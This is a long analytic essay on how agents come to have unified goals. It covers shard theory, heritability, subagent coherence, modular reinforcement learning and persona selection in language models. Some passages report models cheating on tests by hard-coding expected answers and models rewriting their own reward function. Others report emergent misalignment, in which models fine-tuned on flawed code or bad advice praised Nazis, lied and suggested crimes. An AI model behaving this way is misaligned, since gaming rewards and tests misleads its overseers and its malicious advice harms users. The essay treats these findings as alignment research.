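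Turner has withdrawn part of the argument. He had assumed that an agent early in training could not yet have thoughts about reward that training would strengthen. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead a model, step by step, to rewrite its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

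Models often cheat at tasks, for example by writing the expected answers to a test into a program that should have worked them out. Turner replies that a model can exploit a badly designed task without valuing reward. This is true, but as he acknowledges, the same behaviour can come from different motives, so the cheating isn't good evidence for either side. His more basic point, that reward does not automatically give an agent one goal, still stands, so if a trained agent is unified, something else has to explain it.

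### The objection from heritability

Pope and Turner assumed that genes supply only simple reward circuits and that people learn nearly all their values. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that this is close to the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. *Heritability* is the share of the differences among people in a population associated with genetic differences. A 2015 review of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 0.49. Growing up in the same family typically made little difference. According to Miller, political values are about 40 per cent heritable, and food preferences, religious belief and moral attitudes are heritable too.

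Miller adds that the heritability of many traits rises with age. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. He would expect heritability to fall with age if genes only set up reward circuits before birth and everything else came from experience.

Turner replied that shard theory allows reward circuits to vary between people or change over a lifetime. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, says in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that he firmly believes that genes strongly influence personality and that people learn their goals and preferences during their lives. These beliefs are compatible. Suppose twins inherit a reward circuit that responds unusually strongly to other people's approval. They could grow up in different towns, learn everything they value from experience, and still end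 up with similar politics, because each kept seeking out the company that rewarded them most. This could also explain why heritability rises with age, since adults choose more of their surroundings than infants do.

So Miller's figures don't refute the claim that people learn their values. They are stronger evidence against the idea that small differences in a person's history of rewards can lead to very different values. If the home a child grows up in has little lasting effect, either the effects of most such differences fade or the differences that matter occur outside the home.

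Miller and the shard theorists also disagree about what genes can build. The shard theorists argued that genes couldn't directly make people afraid of death, because each brain learns the concept of death for itself and stores it in an unpredictable place. Miller answered that genes build hearts and spines without first scanning a finished one. This doesn't address their argument, because a heart forms in the same place in everyone and a learned concept may not. The Brelands' rooting pigs are better evidence for his view, because they suggest that genes can supply more than a few simple rewards.

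### Learning without reward

In *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (2024), Rishika Bose argues that shard theory captures learning by conditioning but neglects the other ways in which people learn. Bright colours, sudden noises and things that have brought reward can seize people's attention, but people can also direct it themselves, as when they decide to concentrate on a lecture. They can consciously connect experiences from different settings and bring them under one plan. They also imitate one another from infancy, and Bose thinks that most of the ideas behind their long-term plans come from what others have told or shown them.

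A shard theorist can accept much of this. Shard theory already includes a planner and a model of the world, and a person's wish to be healthy can keep her out of the sweet shop before any craving starts. Bose objects that if such plans were certain to succeed, nobody would need to diet. But shard theory allows such plans to fail, as they do for Udell's binge drinker.

Imitation is harder to explain. Joan might read a memoir by a former drinker and come to care about sobriety in one evening, before she has received any reward for abstaining. The theorist could say that the book appealed to shards she already had, such as her pride or her love for her children. That is plausible, but then reward shaped her new value only indirectly. Language models are harder still, because they acquire most of their tendencies from text before they receive any reward. A theory that begins with random connections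 and a first reward doesn't explain where those tendencies came from.

### Byrnes's alternative: innate steering and learned thought

Byrnes agrees that people learn their values, but he thinks the innate part of the brain keeps evaluating their thoughts throughout life. He divides the brain into a large learning system, which includes the cortex and striatum, and a small steering system, built largely by genes, in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning system produces a thought, such as "I'll have the wine". Other learned circuits predict what the thought will lead to, in simple terms the steering system can use, such as a sweet taste or pain. The steering system combines these predictions with what it detects about the body and assigns the thought a value, called its valence. Thoughts with positive valence stay and can start movements, while those with negative valence disappear and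 are replaced by others.

On this account, the brain compares thoughts one after another because each uses much of the cortex. Joan can't fully imagine both drinking the wine and driving home sober at once, so she thinks of one, then the other, and the thought with the better valence survives.

An experiment that Byrnes cites supports a continuing role for innate circuits. Rats learned that a lever appeared just before a squirt of intensely salty water, and they kept away from it. Experimenters then made the rats salt-deficient for the first time. The rats immediately approached the lever, before they had tasted the water in that state. Past reward could not have taught them this. On Byrnes's account, the lever made them expect salt, and the steering system now treated salt as good.

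In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes uses the same mechanism to explain willpower. Someone who is trying to quit smoking finds the thought of a cigarette attractive, but finds the thought of *herself smoking* repellent. She may still grab a cigarette on impulse. She is less likely to carry out an elaborate scheme, such as visiting a friend whose smoky house will weaken her resolve, because she can't plan to defeat her own resolution without thinking about herself, and that unpleasant thought ends the planning. A person can therefore make long, clever plans to serve motives she likes to see in herself, but only short, simple ones to serve mere urges. Byrnes thinks this difference in how attractive the thoughts are fully explains why a self seems to do the planning and side with some motives against others.

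Byrnes describes willpower as holding the attractive thought of oneself firmly in mind so that the urge can't replace it. This is close to what Ainslie calls suppression. Byrnes hypothesizes that it often fails because people innately dislike controlling their attention. As far as he knows, nobody has yet looked for the brain signal that this hypothesis predicts.

Byrnes's theory is also meant to explain why people endorse some of their motives and not others. A hunger striker feels that her wish for freedom is her own and that her hunger is foreign to her. Byrnes holds that both come from innate drives, the first by way of social instincts such as the wish for admiration. They differ in whether she likes the thought of herself acting on them. Such preferences resemble Frankfurt's second-order volitions, but Byrnes gives them no special authority, only better access to planning.

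The steering system chooses without being a second agent, like the selecting circuit in the basal ganglia. It could be called a central chooser because it judges every thought, but it has no understanding of the world and no plans. Byrnes compares the two systems to interlocking gears in a single machine. His theory may describe people better than language models, because a person's reward circuits work all her life, whereas developers usually switch off the reward signal when a model's training ends. After that, the model has only what reward has already produced in it, as in shard theory.

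### Must the parts merge?

Udell says that shards that negotiated perfectly would together resemble an agent with a single *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A well-known argument holds that capable agents are under pressure to become like this. Suppose Joan prefers cider to wine, beer to cider and wine to beer. She starts with a glass of wine and pays a penny each time to swap the wine for cider, the cider for beer and the beer for wine. She ends up with wine again and has lost three pence. *There are no coherence theorems* quotes defenders of the argument, who describe this danger as "being predictably parted from your money for nothing".

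Avoiding such cycles isn't enough to give Joan a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent has one if her preferences meet several conditions. One is *completeness*, which means that for any two options, she either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People's preferences often seem incomplete. Someone may keep a mushroom pizza when offered pepperoni, and keep a pepperoni pizza when offered mushroom, even if the other pizza comes with a small bribe.

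The AI researcher John Wentworth showed that a committee can avoid being exploited without having a utility function of its own. Suppose each member has a utility function and can veto any trade. The committee never accepts a trade that makes a member worse off, so nobody can drain its money through a series of trades. But its choices don't fit a single utility function, because what it ends up with depends on what it had at the start. On this view, an agent with several drives could remain a committee indefinitely.

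Nate Soares, another AI researcher, objects in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* that such a committee passes up some gains. Suppose Joan has one drive for company and one for rest, each with a veto. Next weekend she will be invited either to a party or to a quiet cottage, with equal probability. The party would give the drive for company a utility of 5 and the drive for rest −1. The cottage would give the drive for rest 5 and the drive for company −1. Each drive vetoes the invitation that harms it, so Joan stays at home and both get 0. If the drives agreed in advance to accept either invitation, each would have an expected utility of (5 − 1)/2 = 2. Joan would then act as if she were maximising the sum of the two drives' utilities, which is a single utility function.

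In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell took up this point and described how a committee's members could make such contracts until its preferences were complete. The argument is good, but it depends on several assumptions.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that incomplete preferences need not leave an agent open to loss. Suppose Joan has no preference between an evening at her choir and an evening with her friend, and would still have none if the choir evening came with a worse seat. She might swap the choir evening for the evening with her friend, then swap that for the choir evening with the worse seat, and so lose something for nothing. She can prevent this by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down, which doesn't require her to rank the choir against her friend. More broadly, Thornley argues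 that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to agents who meet certain conditions, but doesn't prove that capable agents must meet them.

Thornley's rule protects Joan from losses but doesn't secure the gain in the weekend example. That gain requires drives that can foresee the invitations, compare probabilities and keep their agreements. Once the party invitation arrives, however, the drive for rest would do better to use its veto after all, and Joan's drives, unlike firms, have no court to enforce their agreements. Ainslie's theory is largely about this difficulty. In Soares's dialogue, the character who speaks for Wentworth similarly replies that real systems commonly avoid being drained of money but much more rarely take every certain gain.

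The parts also have to agree on weights. They could weight the two utilities equally, but each drive would do better with more weight for itself. Wentworth and Lorell leave the choice of weights as a bargaining problem, and bargaining can break down. Fixed weights may also be undesirable, since an animal has to care more about water when it is thirsty. A full utility function can allow for this by counting the animal's thirst as part of each outcome, but then the parts must agree in advance how to weigh their interests in every condition they might meet. It could be easier to keep a standing compromise and renegotiate when circumstances change, even if that means missing some opportunities. The coherence argument gives drives a reason to cooperate, and a stronger one the better they can predict and commit. It does not show that they will merge, so researchers have to measure how closely a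 given language model's choices fit a single preference ordering.

### Subagents as probability distributions

The coherence argument takes the parts' utilities as given. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive them from probabilities, which a neural network produces. They describe a subagent, meaning a part with preferences of its own, as a probability distribution over outcomes. The subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability, so it counts as favouring more probable outcomes.

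To combine two subagents, one raises each one's probability for an outcome to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

P(o) = P<sub>1</sub>(o)^β × P<sub>2</sub>(o)^(1−β) / Z

Here β is the first subagent's weight, and Z is the number that makes the pooled probabilities add up to 1. Each additional subagent adds another factor. This is called logarithmic pooling, and it suits neural networks well because a language model's last step turns a score for each possible token into a probability by taking exponentials. If two parts of the network each add something to the scores, their effects on the probabilities multiply.

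Lee and colleagues then ask when every member gets a higher average utility if outcomes follow the pool than if they follow that member's own distribution. Suppose Joan's evening can end with wine, going home early, or a talk in the kitchen over sparkling water. The two members are her wish to please her friend and her wish to stay sober, and they have equal weights.

| | Wine | Home | Kitchen | Each member's score |
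|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, mild conflict | .07 | .03 | .90 | −0.386 alone |
| Sobriety, mild conflict | .03 | .07 | .90 | −0.386 alone |
| Their pool | .046 | .046 | .908 | −0.381 in the pool |
| Friend, sharp conflict | .60 | .05 | .35 | −0.82 alone |
| Sobriety, sharp conflict | .05 | .60 | .35 | −0.82 alone |
| Their pool | .249 | .249 | .503 | −1.40 in the pool |

In the mild conflict both members gain slightly, because pooling makes the kitchen, which both strongly favour, a little more likely. In the sharp conflict the kitchen also becomes more likely, but each member loses too much of the outcome it likes best. A formula for the gain separates the two effects:

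Δ<sub>i</sub> = H(P<sub>i</sub>) − H(P) − KL(P‖P<sub>i</sub>)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL measures how far the pool departs from the member's own distribution. A member gains only if the pool's entropy is lower than the member's own by more than the KL term. In the mild conflict, the sum is 0.386 − 0.372 − 0.008, or about 0.006.

When there are only two outcomes, the two members can't both gain. Suppose one gives refusing the wine a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6. The pooled probability must lie between these, at about 0.79, so the second member gets more of what it favours and the first gets less. If they favoured opposite outcomes, both would lose. With three or more outcomes, all the members of some sets can gain, but Lee and colleagues prove that for other sets this is impossible, whatever the members' weights.

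Simple averaging never benefits every member, however many outcomes there are. An average is at least as spread out as its members typically are, so under the formula their gains can't be positive overall. In the mild conflict, averaging gives .05, .05 and .90, and each member's score falls to −0.403. Lee and colleagues compare averaging to choosing a dictator at random, which leaves each member exposed to the other's worst choices.

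The test of unanimous gain is stricter than the standard most compromises have to meet, because it compares the pool with a world in which the member has full control. Joan's wish to please her friend isn't guaranteed that control. If a coin toss decided which drive controlled the evening in the sharp conflict, each member's expected score would be −1.51, which is worse than its score of −1.40 in the pool. Staying in a coalition that fails the test may therefore still be better for each drive than leaving it.

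Lee and colleagues also show that a subagent can gain from joining a pool while one of its own components loses. They prove that any distribution can be split into any number of different subagents. The mathematics can therefore describe any model as a coalition, so such a description is not evidence that the model contains a coalition.

### The cost of treating prediction as preference

The theory equates wanting something with giving it a high probability. Lee and colleagues justify this by pointing out that training pushes a language model to maximise the logarithm of the probability it gives to real text. But that measures how accurately the model predicts, and an accurate predictor needn't want what it predicts. A good weather forecaster may give a storm a 90 per cent chance without wanting it. Joan may expect, from long experience, to drink on Friday and still wish very much that she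 won't. The theory implies that the more confidently she expects to drink, the more she wants to.

The theory also measures benefit oddly, because a member's score would be highest if its most probable outcome always happened. The subagent that gives the kitchen .90 would therefore do best if Joan went to the kitchen every time, even though its own distribution gives the other two outcomes some probability. If that distribution fully described what the subagent wanted, any change from it should make the subagent worse off. The small gain in the mild conflict depends on this mismatch between the score and the distribution.

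The identification is more reasonable when developers use reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as they often do. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each original probability by an exponential of the reward, so the change in an answer's log-probability reflects how much reward it receives. Even then, the answer's final probability also depends on how common it was in the original text.

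### A helpful persona and its opposite

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to personas, the characters a language model can express. Some users have reported that training a model to behave well can make it easier to draw out a character with the opposite traits. They call this the Waluigi effect, after a video-game villain who mirrors the hero Luigi.

In the proposed explanation, changing the members' weights changes the log-probability of each outcome by approximately a weighted sum of their preferences. If developers raise the weight of a helpful persona by 0.1 while keeping the model's overall behaviour almost the same, something else must offset the increase. Raising the weight of an exactly opposite persona by 0.1 would do this, if the model contains one.

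The weights must still add up to 1, so the extra 0.2 has to come from other members. Lee and colleagues' simplest version of the result assumes that only the opposed persona may lose weight, which makes it impossible for both to gain. Their general inequality avoids this problem, but it predicts a stronger opposite only if the lost weight comes from roughly neutral members. If it came from other helpful personas, behaviour could stay the same without the villain gaining weight. The requirement that behaviour barely changes is also strong, because developers usually train a helpful persona in order to change what the model does.

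In a second result, Lee and colleagues compare two methods of making harmful outputs less likely while changing the model only by a fixed small amount. One strengthens the helpful persona alone, and the other first brings out the harmful persona and then suppresses it. They prove that, to a first approximation, the second method can reduce the probability of harmful outputs further. Both results are about components of a probability model, which they say need not correspond to any circuit or recognisable character in a real network. If a developer could not find the harmful component, or brought it out and then failed to suppress it fully, the theorem would not guarantee any reduction in harmful outputs.

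## Simulated agents with several rewards

Lee and colleagues' mathematics can describe any model as a coalition, so we can't use it to find out whether having separate parts changes how an agent behaves. A programmer can test this in simulation by giving one agent a separate learner for each need, giving another a single learner for all its needs, and putting both in the same world.

### One learner or several

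Suppose a simulated agent needs food and water. In both designs, a learner estimates the *Q-value* of each action, which is the total reward to expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. In a common method called Q-learning, the learner repeatedly moves its estimate for an action toward

r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the value of the best action available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards exponentially with delay.

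A single learner receives the rewards already added together, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value:

r = r<sub>food</sub> + r<sub>water</sub>; choose a to maximise Q(s, a)

In the modular design, each need has its own reward and its own learner, and the agent adds up their Q-values:

choose a to maximise Q<sub>food</sub>(s, a) + Q<sub>water</sub>(s, a)

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that it matters which of these one adds, using an example with two goals. The agent can eat, drink or wait, and the episode ends as soon as it eats or drinks. If food is worth 10, water is worth 8 and γ is 0.9, the Q-values are as follows.

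| | Eat | Drink | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single learner | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Food learner | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Water learner | 0 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Food and water learners added | 10 | 8 | 16.2 |

The single learner's agent eats, because waiting only delays the meal. In the modular agent, the food learner values waiting as if the agent will eat next, and the water learner as if it will drink next. Only one of these can happen, but the sum counts both, so the agent waits. The values are the same at every step, so it waits forever. Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, whose two options are equally good. Here, though, waiting has the highest total, so breaking ties at random would not help.

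Waiting is worth 18γ here, so the agent eats if γ is below about 0.56. It is better for each learner to base its estimates on what the whole agent does next. If the agent goes on to eat, the water learner's value for waiting falls to 0 and the total falls to 9. According to *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), separate learners trained this way arrive at the best policy for the whole agent, while separate Q-learners do not. The learners then work together because each has adjusted to the agent's overall behavior, much as Dewey thought that habits modify one another.

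### Four needs in a grid world

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs in a simple grid world with four resources, each most plentiful around a different point. The agent started in the middle. It could see the amounts of each resource in its immediate surroundings and the levels of four internal variables, one for each resource. Each level started at 0.5, with a target of 5. At each step, it fell by 0.004 and rose by the amount of its resource on the square the agent moved to. The resources never ran out, but while the agent stayed near one of them, its other levels kept falling. Each agent learned over a single life of 30,000 steps.

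The rewards came from homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory in which reward is a reduction in drive, and drive measures how far the body is from its targets. For the single learner, the drive was

D = √(Σ<sub>i</sub> (5 − h<sub>i</sub>)<sup>4</sup>)

where h<sub>i</sub> is the level of variable i. Each module used the same formula for its own variable only, which reduces to (5 − h<sub>i</sub>)².

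These formulas can give different rewards for the same intake. Suppose the agent is 3 units short of food and 2 short of water, its other levels are on target, and it takes in one unit of water. The water module gets a reward of 4 − 1 = 3, while the single learner gets √(81 + 16) − √(81 + 1), or about 0.79. If the agent were not hungry, the single learner would also get 3. Hunger therefore makes water less rewarding to the single learner. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) notes that experimenters have observed this kind of competition between needs in behaviour, which gives the combined formula some support as a model of animals.

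Dulberg and colleagues gave both agents about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and used the discount factor that suited the single learner best, 0.5. Each agent explored by sometimes acting at random, at a rate that fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, and the researchers varied the length of this decline from one step to 10,000 steps. The single learner did better when the decline was longer. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners even when the decline took only one step.

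Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module benefited from exploration driven by the others. When the agent is very short of water, the water module's Q-values dominate the sum and the agent moves toward water. On the way, the food module learns about squares it would not have led the agent to visit. This is plausible, but a single learner also travels between resources once it knows where they are, so the advantage probably comes early in learning.

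In a second experiment, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through each agent's life. Neither agent had encountered such a value before, and neither could change it. The single learner's other three levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept its levels steady.

The single learner's formula may explain much of this, because the unchangeable need almost eliminated the learner's reward for meeting the others. With one level stuck 15 units above its target, D is at least √(15<sup>4</sup>) = 225. Reducing another shortage from 2 units to 1 then lowers D by only about 0.03, while the module for that need still gets a reward of 3. A single learner with a different formula would not have this problem. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), which studies agents that can reset their own needs, drive is the sum of three squared needs,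 so relieving one need earns the same reward whatever the state of the others. Dulberg and colleagues did not test a single learner with this kind of formula, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of having several learners from the benefit of keeping the rewards independent.

The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports more simulations, in which modular agents coped better with changing environments and with a growing number of needs. It attributes this to exploration and more efficient representations, and suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long been described as having "multiple selves". The simulations show that this design can work well, which is a possible reason for it to have evolved, but they don't show that people's brains use it.

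### Is the adding rule a central chooser?

Russell and Zimdars call the part that adds the Q-values a "central arbitrator", while *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes Dulberg's agent as an example of "decentralized control". Both descriptions are fair, because the addition happens in one place but everything it adds comes from the learners. Adding the values can also favour an action that no drive ranks first, so the agent isn't simply picking a drive to obey. If Joan's wish to please her friend gave the wine 10, going home 0 and a talk in the kitchen 7, and her wish for sobriety gave them 0, 10 and 7, the talk in the kitchen would have the highest total, with 14 against 10 for each of the others.

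Like the selecting circuit in the basal ganglia, the adding rule has no motives of its own. It works only if the learners use comparable scales. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a simulated rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten lowered the rabbit's overall score, because that module then dominated the sum. Dulberg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all four needs the same target, starting level and formula. In doing so, they supplied the common currency that their adding rule requires, although they doubt that the brain measures its needs in one.

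Simpkins and Isbell cite a proof by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas that no rule for combining modules can meet five conditions at once when there are three or more actions. The rule must work for any set of modules, and it must choose an action that they all prefer if there is one. Its choice between two actions must not depend on whether a third is available. Rescaling one module's values must not change the rule's choice, and no module may always get its way. Adding the modules' values together fails the rescaling condition, because rescaling one module can change which action has the highest total.

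Simpkins and Isbell give up the last requirement instead. Their rabbit has an arbitrator with its own reward: 1 for finding food, 0.5 for each step on which the rabbit avoids the wolf without eating, and 0 for meeting the wolf. The arbitrator chooses which module is in charge, and learns to favour the wolf module when the wolf is near and the food module when it is far away. It scored about as well as the adding rule when the modules' reward scales matched, and its score did not fall when the scales differed.

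This arbitrator is a central chooser that learned its role from reward. Training can therefore produce a central chooser, so finding one in an agent would not refute the view that training made the agent what it is. Like the executive in Liu and colleagues' model, the arbitrator avoids the regress because it has only one aim. The programmers had already decided how to weigh safety against food when they wrote its reward.

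### Several rewards in language models

Training a language model on several rewards raises the same question of when to add them. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer gets a total reward. The training program calculates each answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training favours it:

advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

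Suppose an answer earns one point for being correct and one for having the right format. Two answers to one question both have the right format, but only one is correct, so their totals are 1 and 2. On another question, one answer fails on both counts and the other succeeds on both, so their totals are 0 and 2. The advantages are −1 and 1 for both questions, even though the better answer leads by one point on the first question and by two on the second.

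*GDPO* (2026) calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them. The better answer now gets 1 on the first question and 2 on the second, and a final rescaling across the whole batch preserves the difference. GDPO consistently did better than GRPO in tests of tool use, mathematics and programming. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a search agent.

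Even equal weights may not keep the rewards in balance throughout training. In *SAW* (2026), a model learned to use tools under GRPO, and its correctness reward soon stopped rising while its format reward was still changing. *SAW* proposes weights that change with the stage of training but, like GDPO, still trains one network. These results support Dulberg and colleagues' worry that adding rewards too early discards useful information, but they don't show that each reward needs its own learner.

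### One reward, two goals

Programmers gave all these agents separate rewards, but a maze-solving network developed two goals from a single reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to find cheese, which was always somewhere in the five-by-five area of squares in the maze's top right corner. The network got a reward only for reaching the cheese, but going to the corner had nearly always brought it close. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project that Alex Turner supervised, examined what the network had learned.

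Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere and ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese forked from the route to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, and in many of the others it headed for the corner. Three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy. Always guessing that it would gives 71.4 per cent. The straight-line distance mattered even after allowing for the length of the path, which suggests that the network was more attracted to cheese that appeared close.

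The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose activity marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

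Changing one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network was often enough to send the agent to a part of the maze with no cheese. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network probably had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

Mini and colleagues also recorded the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese. When they subtracted the difference as the network ran, it often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. A similar adjustment for the corner drew the network further toward the top right, and applying both adjustments at once produced both effects. But adding the cheese difference instead of subtracting it did not make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner adjustment did not make it avoid the corner, so the adjustments did not simply control the strength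 of each goal.

These findings fit shard theory. The network acted as a single agent even though it did not pursue the same goal in every maze, and researchers could weaken one goal while the other could still guide the network. But they studied the finished network, so they did not observe reward producing either tendency. They found channels for the cheese but no corresponding circuit for the corner, and they did not rule out a part that arbitrates between the two. There is also no sign that the tendencies bargained, as shards in a more capable agent supposedly do.

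Researchers have tested larger agents for a related problem, failing to keep to one goal over a long task. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes tests that measure how far language-model agents drift from their goals. It also cites Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which agents failed to behave consistently over long periods. These tests measure behavior, so they can reveal drift but not whether it comes from competing goals inside the model or from something simpler, such as losing track of earlier information.

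### A drive without a stated objective

The maze network was rewarded for reaching its intended goal. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) asks whether a useful drive can develop in a controller that receives neither a reward nor a description of its task. The title comes from a proposed design in which an "id" would determine what an agent keeps pursuing and an "ego", such as a language model, would work out how. This division resembles Aristotle's distinction between character and deliberation.

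The experiment simulated a single-celled creature moving around a dish. A controller with at most twenty adjustable parameters steered the body, helped by a weak built-in push toward an estimate of where the food was. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When that lifetime ran out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller took over the same body. Controllers that stayed near food therefore lasted longer and left more copies. Shkolnikov ran each condition three times, with 2,048 lineages each time.

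In the first world, the built-in push was fairly accurate. Selection unexpectedly produced controllers that pushed steadily backward, which stopped the body from turning and let it settle just inside the food area. These controllers did not use sensory input, although a hand-built controller that used it performed better.

In the second world, the estimate of the food's position was out of date, so a constant push no longer worked well. The best one kept the body near food 40.5 per cent of the time. Controllers that evolved to use their senses kept it there 68.4, 74.0 and 85.6 per cent of the time in the three runs, all above the hand-built controller's 67.4 per cent.

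Shkolnikov then swapped left and right in the food sensor. Populations that could no longer change fell below 1 per cent, because their controllers now steered away from food. Populations that could still mutate recovered to above 40.5 per cent in all three runs. In another test, the food moved to a different source, and the mutating populations again did better.

Shkolnikov acknowledges that longer survival near food acts as a standard of fitness for the population, even though no controller receives it as a reward. The experiment therefore shows that selection can produce a drive without instructions to the controller, much as evolution does. This differs from habituation because each controller keeps the same settings throughout its life and only the population changes. Three runs are too few to compare methods of adaptation reliably.

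The creature had only one need, so the experiment could not test how several drives become one agent. Shkolnikov cites Dulberg and colleagues' modular agents as a reason to think a practical id could contain several competing drives. The experiment also did not connect the drive to a language model or any other general reasoner, so it is unknown whether such a reasoner would serve the drive, as the proposal intends, or begin to overrule it.

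## Experiments on training a character into language models

A language model starts with far more than Shkolnikov's simulated creature did, because it has learned from text how nurses, swindlers and teenagers write before anyone trains it to be helpful. Training it to behave in a certain way might then add a habit that operates only in situations like the training examples, build a new character, or select one of the characters the model can already produce.

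Training a model on a narrow task can help show whether training adds separate habits, builds a character from nothing, or selects an existing character. Suppose developers train a model to secretly add security flaws to code. If training adds separate habits, the model should write insecure code but otherwise behave as before. If training builds a character from nothing, a few thousand programs shouldn't determine how the model answers medical questions, because they have nothing to do with medicine. If training selects an existing character, the model's medical answers should also change, becoming more like those of people who sabotage code.

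Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, defend a version of the selection view. They hold that a model learns from its first training text to simulate many characters, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On a strict version of this idea, each training example is evidence about who is writing. Suppose the model starts with a 99 per cent probability that the writer is a careful assistant and a 1 per cent probability that the writer is a saboteur. A careful assistant leaves an unrequested flaw in 2 per cent of programs, and a saboteur in 60 per cent. After one flawed program, the probability of a saboteur is

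(0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.23

After a second flawed program, the probability is about 0.90. If the user had asked for a flawed program, either character would have written one, and the probability would hardly have changed. Marks and colleagues think the strict version goes too far, partly because later training creates some internal features that the original model didn't have. But it explains how a narrow lesson could have broad effects.

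### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not requested and the answer did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the trained model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behavior that conflicts with what the developers intended.

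In the control experiments, training on secure code did not cause the wider misconduct, and neither did training on the same kind of flawed code when the user's request explained that it was for teaching. So the flaws alone didn't seem to cause the misconduct, and what writing them implied about the writer seemed to matter.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They then asked each copy 44 test questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on wrong answers in any one subject produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did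 not. For example, a copy trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a different model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains no description of a villain, so they suggest the training drew on something the model had already learned. Some of the trained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

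To look for that earlier learning, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the bad training. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly responded, in ordinary web text, to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed them. Several other strong features responded to sarcasm.

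Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four models with public parameters. When they strengthened single features in a well-behaved model, up to 62 per cent of its answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for the material behind these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is good evidence for selection, because the features that produced the bad conduct came from text the model had learned from long before anyone trained it on bad advice.

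### Linked dispositions or lost restraint

The spread suggests that the model's dispositions are linked. Someone who tells strangers to ignore a brake warning is probably reckless about other things too, and a network trained to predict what people write can use that fact. If it represents many kinds of recklessness with the same features, training that strengthens one kind will strengthen the others. Dewey thought a person's habits become linked through her own actions, whereas the model's links apparently come from training on text about other people.

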